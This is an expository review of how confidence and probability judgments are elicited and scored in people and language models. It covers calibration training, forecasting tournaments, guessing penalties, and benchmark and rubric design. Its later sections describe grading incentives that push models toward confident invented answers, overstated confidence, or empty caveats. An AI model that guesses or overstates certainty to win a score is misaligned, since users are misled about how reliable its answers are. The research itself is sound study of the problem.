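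The size of the advantage is less certain because some of the published figures are inconsistent. Dai and Wang report 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same comparison of right and wrong answers that Burleigh used. But Gemini gave a score of 100 to roughly two thirds of its right answers and to nearly as large a share of its wrong ones. Even if its other scores had separated the remaining right and wrong answers perfectly, the figure could not have exceeded about 0.65. Gemini's 75% accuracy on the mathematics problems is also surprisingly low for a leading model of 2026. Burleigh's results independently support the clustering, but the advantage of the 0–20 scale needs to be replicated.

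The improvement in calibration depends heavily on how answers are grouped. The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. With groups of equal width, GPT-5.2's average gap on MMLU fell from 8.2 points on the 0–100 scale to 5.4 on the 0–20 scale. With groups containing equal numbers of answers, it fell only from 5.1 to 4.8. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern. Most of the apparent gain came from where the clusters of confidence scores fell relative to the group boundaries.

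Raising the bottom of the scale did more harm. A range of 20–100 made little difference, but on a range of 60–100 all six models became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2's score on this measure fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The models kept their confidence ratings near the top of the scale instead of spreading them across the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and only about 3 points on the 60–100 scale.

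Some of that decline may come from converting the answers to a common scale. A score of 95 converts to 0.95 on a 0–100 scale, but to (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875 on a 60–100 scale. Dai and Wang used 0.9 and 0.95 as cutoffs for high confidence, so a model that still answered 95 on the 60–100 scale would fall below both. Whether the model or the conversion causes the decline, a designer has no good reason to use a range like 60–100.

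### "Confidence", "probability" and assigned roles

People and models may interpret "How confident are you?" differently from "What is the probability that your answer is correct?" The second question has a definite meaning, so researchers can check the responses against accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared the two wordings and found that asking for a probability was the most effective improvement for small models. For larger models, the best prompt combined that wording with a fuller description of uncertainty and the five examples, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 7 points.

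Two of their three comparisons also changed the scale from 0–100 to 0–1, so the word "probability" may not account for all of the improvement in those two. The third changed the wording and kept the scale at 0–1. The researchers also used their prompts to explain why one earlier group had reported good calibration and another had reported poor calibration. When they ran both groups' basic prompts on the same models, the first group's prompt still gave better-calibrated scores, especially with large models.

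Developers often assign the model a role in the system prompt, such as an expert or a cautious adviser, but the evidence on whether this changes stated confidence is thin and mixed. Burleigh avoided giving the models a human persona because Xu and colleagues had found that such prompts can distort stated confidence. Dai and Wang, however, told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster and saw almost no change on MMLU. Its score for separating right from wrong answers moved from 0.94 to 0.93 on the 0–100 scale and from 0.97 to 0.96 on the 0–20 scale. Reversing the labels, so that the lowest number meant certainty, lowered both scores by only 0.03.

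These results may be compatible, because a role could change the level of confidence, and so the calibration, without changing how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A test of roles therefore has to measure both calibration and this separation. It should also include a prompt that has no role but asks for the same answer format, since a role often comes with other instructions about tone and length. The next section covers advice on how to forecast, which is a different kind of instruction.

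The clearest contrary evidence on wording comes from Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They tested 10 ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using prompts with different wording but the same meaning. They compared scores only when the model had given equivalent answers, and found that most methods produced much the same confidence. Only one method asked the model to state its confidence. The others used sources such as token probabilities, the model's internal activity or a separately trained model.

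Stable scores can be uninformative. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues showed that an estimator that always reports 50% can score perfectly on both stability and calibration. Most of the real methods also did poorly at giving different scores to answers with different meanings. A model that reports 95 for nearly everything would also pass a stability test, because its score rarely changes. Xia and colleagues' result is compatible with the clustering that Dai and Wang found, and it suggests that small changes in wording matter less than changes to the scale or the answer options.

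### Human defaults and favorite numbers

A person's 50 and a model's 95 may both be given in place of an actual judgment, but they answer different questions. The surveys asked people about events in the world, whereas Dai and Wang asked models about answers they had just given. For a model that is right about 80% of the time, 50 would usually be too low. To find out whether models also use 50% to mean "I don't know", researchers would need to ask them about the same unlikely events.

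Changing the scale's range helps distinguish a default level of certainty from a preference for particular numbers. A model that defaults to 95% of the way up the scale should report 98 on a 60–100 scale and 69 on a 0–73 scale, while one that favors round numbers should report 95 and 70. On the 0–73 scale, between 71% and 83% of the models' answers were multiples of five, although only about 20% of the available numbers are. On a 3–38 scale, 58% to 68% of answers were still multiples of five, and between 9% and 21% fell clearly outside the permitted range.

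These results suggest a preference for certain numbers more than a fixed level of certainty. Dai and Wang attribute this preference to how often those numbers appear in training text. They show that two models, when choosing a score from 0 to 100, gave more than 92% of the next-token probability to multiples of five. But those probabilities produce the reported scores, so they describe the preference without identifying its cause. Later training could also have caused it, and people favor round numbers too. Comparing a model before and after each stage of training, as Ling and colleagues did for the "Unknown" option, would be more informative about the cause.

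Partition dependence comes instead from the number of outcomes a person has in mind. A model would show the same effect if its forecast moved toward 1/n as the list of outcomes grew, even when the scale stayed the same. The closest resemblance so far is in the logic problems with a third option, where models chose "Cerulean" to mean "uncertain", much as people write 50 to mean "no idea". Both used an available answer to express something it doesn't literally mean.

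### What to fix and report

When the respondents are people, the designer should show the numerical scale, leave the slider without a starting position, and ask separately whether the respondent has any idea of the answer. If the question lists categories, the designer should choose them before collecting data and show some respondents the same possibilities divided differently. An average alone would hide a spike at 50%, so the report should include the full distribution of answers.

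For models, the designer should publish the whole prompt, including any role in the system prompt, any example scores and the labels at the ends of the scale. Asking for the probability that the answer is correct is clearer than asking for "confidence". A scale of 0–20 is reasonable and 0–100 is acceptable, provided that every model in a comparison gets the same scale. The order of the reply also matters. Burleigh had the models commit to a judgment before stating their confidence, so that the number would refer to a finished answer.

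The designer should also count the replies that don't match the requested format. In a pilot, Dai and Wang found that about 8% of replies gave a range or a fraction when the prompt didn't require a whole number. Dropping such replies can change the results if they come mostly from difficult questions. If there is an "Unknown" option, the designer should record how often the model chooses it and how accurately the model answers the same questions without it.

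Finally, the designer should run a sample of the questions in a second format before relying on any one number. If one model looks better than another on a 0–100 scale but worse on a 0–20 scale, the comparison depends on the scale, and readers need to see both results.

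## Coaching people and models to report probabilities

People who have never practiced stating probabilities can give poor answers even to a well-designed question. Some coaching tries to improve their judgment, for example by showing them how often they were right when they said 90%. Other coaching explains how the scoring works and which answers it rewards. Explaining the score does little harm when honesty is the best strategy, but it encourages distorted reports when the score rewards something else.

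### Practice with feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 training sessions, in each of which they made 200 probability judgments and then received detailed feedback. Their judgments improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

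Such sudden learning suggests that people adjusted their numbers rather than getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who learns that only 75% of their "90%" answers were right can correct much of their overconfidence by saying 75% instead. A follow-up three months to a year later supports this explanation. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 two-option questions on geography and history to 15 of the trained people, 12 untrained people, and 8 experts, including themselves, who had read the research on overconfidence.

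| Group | Correct | Average overconfidence | Answers called certain | Certain answers that were right | Response to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +6 points | 22% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | −3 points | 10% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75% | −7 points | 8% | 97% | 0.60 |

The last column shows the rise in confidence from hard to easy questions divided by the rise in accuracy, so an ideal respondent would score 1. Trained people were much less likely to claim certainty wrongly, but their confidence followed difficulty no better than that of untrained people. The experts' confidence followed difficulty better, but they were all underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the experts had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, and the trained group may have looked well calibrated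 partly because the test happened to match the difficulty of their training.

Explaining calibration to people without giving them feedback had no detectable effect. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) gave 71 people 200 questions with either short instructions or three pages explaining calibration. The long version compared the records of two imaginary people, one perfectly calibrated and one not. Both groups were overconfident by about 10 points, and no measure differed significantly between them.

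Giving people a specific task, writing down why their answer might be wrong, worked better. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people look for evidence supporting their chosen answer and ignore evidence against it. The task reduced overconfidence, even with only the short instructions. It can change what a person believes, whereas a warning about overconfidence may change only the number they report.

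A modern commercial course combines feedback, warnings and exercises of this kind. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after the course, which lasted three to four hours. It taught them to compare a bet on their own answer with a spin of a wheel whose chance of winning equalled their stated probability, and to lower their confidence if they preferred the wheel. It also told them to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why.

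The analysts answered questions about city populations in two formats. When they gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true figure, they began very overconfident and improved greatly. When they judged statements true or false, they began underconfident and became more so. Averaged over both formats, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21 points to 1, which would look nearly perfect to anyone who didn't separate the formats. Analysts who improved more in one format were no more likely to improve in the other.

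Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and did not teach analysts to recognize when they were right. This outcome was likely because the course materials discussed overconfidence far more than underconfidence. The study had no untrained comparison group, but taking the test twice would not obviously lower people's confidence in both formats.

### Training for a forecasting tournament

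From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world politics and economics. The tournament could show whether coaching helps people predict events, which trivia questions can't do because someone already knows the answers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the first two years of the winning team's experiments, in which participants forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date.

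The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to about 45 minutes of online probability training. It taught them to start with how often the event had happened in a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. It also advised them to average estimates from different sources, use trends cautiously, and watch for overconfidence and other biases. Everyone who forecast enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy.

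The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks that a question was open. The scores use Brier's original scale, on which 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | Year 1, untrained | Year 1, trained | Year 2, untrained | Year 2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

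A gain of about 10% is large for 45 minutes of training, and trained forecasters remained more accurate than untrained ones in all four years of the tournament. But they still scored badly on some questions, including one about deadly clashes in the South or East China Sea. The best forecasters started near the historical rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. Then, on December 11, 2011, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which settled the question as a yes. Trained teams averaged 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

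To find out what had improved, Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability.

Variability depends on the events, not the forecaster. Resolution measures discrimination, so higher resolution improves the score. In the tournament, training improved both calibration and resolution, so it did more than lower everyone's confidence.

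Lower confidence still accounted for most of the reduction in overconfidence. Moore et al. (2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts from the first three years, comparing the probability forecasters gave their favored outcome with how often that outcome occurred.

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Favored outcome occurred | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
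| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

For people working alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by 0.8, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and one third from better predictions. The proportions were similar in teams. Even the untrained forecasters were much better calibrated than people in most laboratory studies, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 9 points. The forecasters received their scores regularly, as weather forecasters do, and this feedback may also have helped the effects of training last.

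People can make better predictions without knowing more. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used a statistical model to separate three sources of error in the tournament forecasts. Bias here is a consistent tendency to give change too high or too low a probability. Information is the part of a forecaster's judgment that varies with the actual outcome. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, such as when a forecaster raises a probability after reading an irrelevant news story.

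For people working alone, reduced noise accounted for a 6.2% improvement in the Brier score in the model, reduced bias for 0.8%, and added information for none. In teams, reduced noise again contributed the most (10.0%), while added information and reduced bias contributed about 1% each. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training helped people turn vague impressions into consistent numbers. For example, a trained person may notice that 95% implies odds of 19 to 1, while 90% implies only 9 to 1.

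This result fits the gains in both calibration and resolution. Noise pushes some forecasts too close to 0 or 100%, which looks like overconfidence, and it can give likely and unlikely events the same forecast. Removing it therefore improves both measures without any new knowledge. The split depends on the model's assumptions, including that forecasters are unaware of their own noise and bias. *How does training improve individual forecasts?* (Karimi Motahhar and Gruca, 2025) reports a partly similar result, using another model and 39,481 initial forecasts. In both years studied, training reduced errors that run in opposite directions at the two ends of the scale, such as putting unlikely events too low and likely ones too high. In the second year, but not the first, it also reduced errors that run in the same direction across the scale.

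The experiments tested the training as a package, so they can't show which advice worked. In the final year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used to explain each forecast. Citing comparison classes was associated with better scores, but that may be because more careful forecasters cited them more often.

### Why "do not guess" is bad exam advice

Teachers who coach students for exams usually know the scoring formula, and some still give advice that lowers their students' scores. Suppose each question has five options, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, and a blank earns 0. A blind guess has an expected score of

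1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.

A student who can rule out one option and guesses among the other four expects

1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625.

The expected gain rises to 0.167 points when the student rules out two options and 0.375 when they rule out three. By the threshold formula, a quarter-point penalty makes answering worthwhile above a 20% chance of being right, which is the chance a blind guess has. The student's best option has at least a 20% chance if the five probabilities add up to 100%. Answering is therefore never worse on average than leaving a blank, and any real knowledge makes it better.

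"Do not guess" discourages students from using this partial knowledge. A student who can rule out two options on each of 20 questions earns nothing by leaving them all blank, but earns 3.3 points on average by guessing, with only about a 6% chance of losing points overall. The advice would make sense with a much larger penalty, such as 3 points, because then even a student who had narrowed the options to two should leave the question blank.

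In 1993, Budescu and Bar-Hillel showed that, under penalties set to cancel out the expected gain from blind guessing, a rational student who wants the highest expected score never does better by skipping a question. They recognized that real students misjudge their knowledge and may have other goals, which makes it hard to write instructions that suit everyone. For example, a student who has learned something false may confidently choose the wrong option and do worse than chance. Budescu and Bar-Hillel therefore favored counting only the right answers, which makes the best strategy obvious.

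People also know more than they think when they say they are guessing. In the follow-up by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, a report of 50% should have meant a blind choice between two options, but on the easier questions those choices were right about 59% of the time, even among the experts. If a right answer had earned 1 point and a wrong answer had lost 1, people who skipped these questions would have given up about 0.18 points per question on average.

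Penalties for wrong answers hurt some groups more than others because willingness to guess varies. Baldiga (2014) gave people practice questions from a history test used in American college admissions. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. With a small penalty, women skipped more questions than men who knew the material equally well, and differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Participants who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge, so the scores partly measured willingness to guess.

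Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found a similar pattern when Chile removed the penalty from its national university entrance exam. The gender gap in skipped questions shrank, and so did the gap in scores, mainly among high performers and in certain subjects. The study compared results before and after the policy change, so other changes could have contributed, but its findings agree with the randomized experiment and come from an exam with serious consequences.

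Budescu and Bar-Hillel's recommendation serves a different purpose from the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalize language models for wrong answers, although the two appear to conflict. An examiner who wants to rank students by knowledge can tolerate lucky guesses, which largely average out over a long exam. But a developer who wants a model to stop making false statements can't ignore its guesses, because users may believe them.

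### Marking confidence as well as answers

An examiner can ask students how sure they are and score their answers in a way that rewards honesty. Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed a system in which students choose one of three levels of certainty for each answer.

| Certainty chosen | Marks if right | Marks if wrong | Best choice when chance of being right is |
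|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | Above 80% |

A student with a 75% chance of being right expects 1 mark at medium certainty and 0.75 at either low or high, so claiming too much or too little certainty lowers the expected mark by the same amount. A student guessing on a true-or-false question expects to gain 0.5 marks at low certainty but to lose 1.5 at high certainty.

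Teachers can explain these thresholds without encouraging distortion, because a student who uses them to get the best score also reports confidence honestly. The quarter-point exam gives students no reason to reveal uncertainty, because leaving a question blank never scores higher on average than answering it. Confidence-based marking still requires students to know how sure they should be, and repeated practice with the marks gives them the kind of feedback that helped in the calibration experiments.

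### When only the top forecaster wins

A proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty if the only prize goes to the person with the best score. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has an 80% chance, and the one with the higher quadratic score wins $100. If both report 80%, they tie. If one reports 81% instead, that person wins whenever the event happens. The exaggeration lowers their expected score by only 0.0001 points, but raises their chance of winning from even to 80%.

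Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that a forecaster who cares about beating a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 100%, even under a proper scoring rule. Such forecasters' reports will look overconfident when compared with the outcomes, although their beliefs may be well calibrated. Coaching them to be humbler wouldn't help, because they are exaggerating on purpose. A reader who knows how much they exaggerate could correct for it.

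In a large contest, the winner usually needs luck as well as skill. Extreme forecasts lower a contestant's average score but make very high scores more likely, which helps if only first place is rewarded.

The IARPA tournament had some of these incentives. Payments were flat, but leaderboards showed the top 10% of forecasters in each condition, and the organizers moved the top 2% from the first year into elite teams. Moore's team found that forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time, compared with 90% of those made with 95% confidence. They compare early forecasts of this kind to "swinging for the fences" in baseball. Mellers and colleagues instead blame a failure to update. The forecasts alone don't show whether people were gambling on a high rank or were too sure.

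Witkowski and colleagues designed a contest that still has one winner but restores the incentive to be honest. After each event, a lottery gives one point to one of the n forecasters, and the forecaster with the most points at the end wins the prize. A forecaster's chance of getting the point is

(1 + own score − average score of the others)/n,

where the scores come from a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1. In the example with two forecasters, honest reports give each a 50% chance of the point. If one of them reports 100% instead, that person's expected score falls from 0.84 to 0.80 and the chance of getting the point falls to 48%. Narrowly beating the rival no longer earns a special reward.

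Like this lottery, the binarized scoring rule turns scores into chances of winning. The lottery guarantees honesty only if the events are independent. It may also give the prize to someone other than the best forecaster, although this becomes less likely with more events. Organizers who do not need a single winner can pay each forecaster according to their own score.

### Forecasting advice in a model's prompt

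Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice like the tournament's helps language models by trying 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then tested longer combinations of advice, adding OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Most of the prompts made almost no difference to accuracy. Mentioning base rates (how often similar events happen) helped slightly. Telling models to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting with a base rate and revising it for each piece of evidence, made their forecasts clearly worse.

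In theory, Bayesian reasoning starts from base rates, so these opposite results are surprising. One possible explanation is that a formal procedure sounds more rigorous but makes it easy to count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose the base rate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a model reads three news stories that each seem to double the odds. Doubling the odds three times gives 8 to 9, or 47%. If all three stories repeat one original report, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 9, or 18%. This explanation would still need to be tested.

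The benefit from mentioning base rates is small compared with the effect of the tournament training, although the studies used different questions and measures. The human forecasters also did exercises, received scores for months and could apply what they had learned to later questions. A prompt resembles the three pages of instructions that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested in 1981, which explained calibration clearly but had no effect. Similar advice probably also appears many times in models' training data, so repeating it may add little.

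Schoenegger and colleagues studied models from 2024, and the 2026 evidence on current models is indirect. Dai and Wang gave models a forecaster role, and Wang and colleagues told models to act on their stated confidence. Neither changed much, but both experiments used questions with known answers rather than future events, so they don't rule out a benefit for forecasting.

Advice to "avoid overconfidence" is risky because it doesn't specify how much to lower probabilities or on which questions. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on hard questions and is right 75% of the time, and reports 70% on an equal number of easy questions and is right 80% of the time. A prompt that lowers every answer by 5 points eliminates the model's average overconfidence, but increases its underconfidence on easy questions from 10 points to 15. The Canadian analysts' course had this kind of effect, which an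 average over all the questions would have hidden.

None of the model experiments described here tested that instruction separately on questions where the model was overconfident and questions where it was underconfident. Such a test should also include a prompt that asks the model to list reasons its answer might be wrong, since doing so helped people when a long explanation did not. A closer equivalent to the 1980 training would put the model's own record in the prompt, such as the fact that only 80% of its last 200 answers at "95%" were right. This would give the model the size of its past error, although it might still learn only to lower its numbers.

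## Writing grading rubrics for uncertain answers

A rubric that only the grader sees still affects language models, because developers keep the training methods and models that score best. If the rubric gives no credit for "I don't know", this selection favors guessing.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary models. Model A admits when it is unsure and never invents an answer, while Model B is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and a guess on the others has a 10% chance of being right. If graders mark every reply right or wrong, A scores 60 and B averages 64, so a developer who looks only at the score will release B, even though it also gives about 36 false answers.

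Kalai and colleagues later found the same conflict in real models. They used the method described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives average scores when the prompt did not mention scoring.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary answers | Accuracy, with the method | Errors cost 1 point, ordinary answers | Errors cost 1 point, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
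| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who judges by accuracy would reject the method for all four models, while one who subtracts a point for each error would adopt it for all four, even though the models' prompts were the same. But companies don't always follow a single score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly below the older o4-mini's.

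### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Without a penalty for errors, an answer's expected score is p, the respondent's probability that the grader will accept it. Abstaining scores 0, so guessing is never worse on average.

Kalai and colleagues prove the stronger result that the best guess always beats abstaining. They assume a finite number n of possible answers, at least one of which is correct. The respondent's probabilities for the n answers then add up to at least 1, so the largest is at least 1/n, which is above zero. For example, a model that knows nothing about someone's birthday still has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it.

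The proof doesn't apply when "I don't know" is the correct answer. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes such questions. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The grader gives credit for answering that there isn't enough information to tell.

Grading mistakes make guessing even more attractive. Language models used as graders sometimes accept long but incorrect answers, even in mathematics. If a grader accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p + (1 − p)f. When f is 5%, an answer that the model knows is wrong earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

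### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

| Benchmarks | What they test | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Multiple-choice knowledge and science | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | Reasoning | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Competition mathematics | None |
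| IFEval | Following detailed instructions | None intended |
| SWE-bench | Fixing faults in software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | None |
| WildBench | Replies to real users' requests | A little |

WildBench may encourage guessing. Its graders use a 10-point scale on which a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem earns 3 or 4. A "fair" reply, which may have faults such as factual errors or hallucinations, earns 5 or 6. A grader who follows these descriptions could score an invented answer higher than an admission of ignorance.

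The survey covers prominent benchmarks rather than a random sample, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some tests do penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. They doubt that separate tests like this will change much while the main leaderboards reward guessing, because a developer who reduces false answers can still fall in the most-watched rankings.

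### When an error costs a point

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's models. The last row of the table shows the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Score if errors cost 1 point | −0.04 | −0.51 |

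The model that guesses more wins by 2 points on accuracy and loses by 47 points once an error costs as much as a right answer earns. A much smaller penalty is enough to reverse the order. If an error costs L points, the scores are equal when

0.22 − 0.26L = 0.24 − 0.75L,

which gives L = 0.04. By the threshold formula, a penalty of 0.04 makes answering worthwhile at anything above about a 4% chance of being right. The accuracy ranking therefore suits only users who would want an answer even when it is almost certainly wrong.

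A penalty of 1 point isn't right for every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that overstating an elevator's weight limit on a capacity sign does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student study. A general benchmark has to use one penalty for errors with very different consequences, publish results at several penalties, or have experts set a penalty for each question.

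### Graders that react to tone

Grading replies as right, wrong or absent doesn't account for hedged replies such as "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain." Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap. SimpleQA instructs graders to accept a hedged reply if it contains the full correct answer and nothing that contradicts it. Under that rule, "I think" doesn't affect the grade, so the model has no incentive to use the phrase accurately or to misuse it. Without such an instruction, a grader may mark a reply down for expressing doubt.

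In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding phrases of certainty or doubt to an answer changes a model judge's verdict. In their benchmark, EMBER, some judges evaluated one answer at a time, and others chose between two. The phrases affected every judge they tested, including GPT-4o. The judges tended to mark down answers with either kind of phrase, but they penalized doubt more than certainty.

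Those judges are now old, and newer ones can be accurate overall. When Moon gave SimpleQA's grading instructions to Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, the model's verdicts matched carefully checked labels on 97% of 240 randomly chosen replies. This doesn't rule out a bias against hedging, because hedged correct answers may have been rare in the sample. Measuring that bias requires comparing versions of an answer that differ only in tone, as EMBER does.

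Even a small bias against hedged answers can affect a close ranking. Suppose a judge accepts 98% of right answers stated plainly and 90% of those stated with doubt. A model that hedges 30% of its right answers then loses credit for an extra 2.4 of every 100 right answers (0.3 × 8). If it is right on 90% of the questions, its measured accuracy is about 2 points lower than that of a model that gives the same answers without hedging.

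People also favor confident wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined human preference data used to train models and found that raters were biased against text expressing uncertainty. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested tone more directly by having models write more and less assertive replies. It found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people thought they saw.

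Preferring confident answers is sometimes reasonable. If confident answers are right 80% of the time and hedged ones 60% of the time, a rater who can't check the facts should prefer the confident answer. The preference becomes a bias when it persists between answers of equal quality. Training models on the preference also undermines the reason for it, because a model can learn to sound confident without becoming more accurate, which makes its tone a less reliable sign of accuracy.

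Developers often use these human choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply and then supplies the reward in later training. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, regardless of answer quality. Training a language model against such a reward model would push it toward claiming high confidence, even if no rubric rewards it. The next section covers attempts to correct this by adding a calibration term to the reward.

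### Overconfidence across training stages

Moon tested whether overconfidence grew during training in the four open model families described earlier, whose developers publish versions from each stage. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies, and in preference training it then learns to make preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. Moon gave each model's versions from these two stages 500 multiple-choice questions and measured overconfidence as the average probability the model gave its chosen option minus the share of its choices that were right.

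Overconfidence rose in all four model families between the two stages, by an average of 0.093, or about 9 percentage points. This was mostly because the models became more confident, since accuracy fell by only half a point, which could be chance.

Most of this change disappears after temperature scaling, a correction that divides the model's raw scores for the options by a single number, T, before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together but keeps their order. For example, if a model gives two options 95% and 5%, the odds are 19 to 1. Setting T = 2 changes the odds to √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, which gives probabilities of about 81% and 19%.

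Moon fitted the best temperature T for each version and found that preference training had changed the remaining calibration error by between −0.015 and +0.006, depending on the model family. The models' ability to give right choices higher probabilities than wrong ones also stayed nearly the same. Preference training had therefore mostly exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them. Moon notes that Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when models trained on human feedback looked poorly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature.

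These results don't show that raters' preference for a confident tone made the models overconfident. The measurement used the probabilities of option letters, which have no tone, and any training that repeatedly makes one reply more likely than another could sharpen those probabilities. The comparison is also observational, and the four model families are closely related, with preference data from effectively only two sources.

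All four model families scored better after preference training than before it under the stated 75% threshold described earlier, so the sharper probabilities did not make their decisions worse in every respect. Rescaling the option probabilities can't fix written confidence, such as "I'm certain," because it doesn't change the reply.

### Paying for caveats

A rubric can also have the opposite flaw and reward hedging that conveys nothing. If a rubric gives 8 points for correct content and 2 for acknowledging uncertainty, whether or not the content is correct, a caveat raises the expected score by 2 at every level of confidence. The best strategy is then to add a caveat to every answer, even when the question is what the capital of France is. The same reasoning makes guessing the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but this rubric always rewards expressing doubt instead.

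The rubric can avoid this by making the value of the caveat depend on the outcome. If a caveat earns 2 points when the answer is wrong and costs 2 when it is right, its expected value is

2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p,

where p is the chance that the answer is right. The caveat is then worth adding only when p is below 50%. Changing the two amounts moves the cutoff. A caveat that earns 1 point on a wrong answer and costs 4 on a right one, for example, is worthwhile only when p is below 20%.

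Rubrics for medical questions are harder to write because some caveats belong in a good answer. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote criteria for grading replies to 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. One group of conversations tests how models respond under uncertainty. Doctors can write criteria for a particular case, so a reply might earn points for asking about a patient's kidney function before suggesting a dose, rather than for mentioning risk in general.

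Such criteria still favor long replies if most of the criteria add points and few subtract them. A model that lists ten possible warnings is more likely to include the three on the doctor's list than a model that picks out three. It loses no points for the unnecessary warnings unless the rubric penalizes irrelevant or excessive caution. HealthBench's format allows such penalties, but someone has to anticipate the fault and write a criterion for it.

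Rubrics for long factual answers can reward a different kind of caution, which is saying very little. Suppose one biography contains 40 claims, 32 of them correct, and another contains 10 claims, all correct. If the grader counts only the share of claims that are correct, the shorter biography scores 100% and the longer one 80%. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) combined that share with a measure of how many correct facts the answer supplied, up to a chosen target. With a target of 64 facts, the longer biography scores 0.62 and the shorter one 0.27. These scores depend on the target, and with a target of 10 the shorter biography would score a perfect 1.

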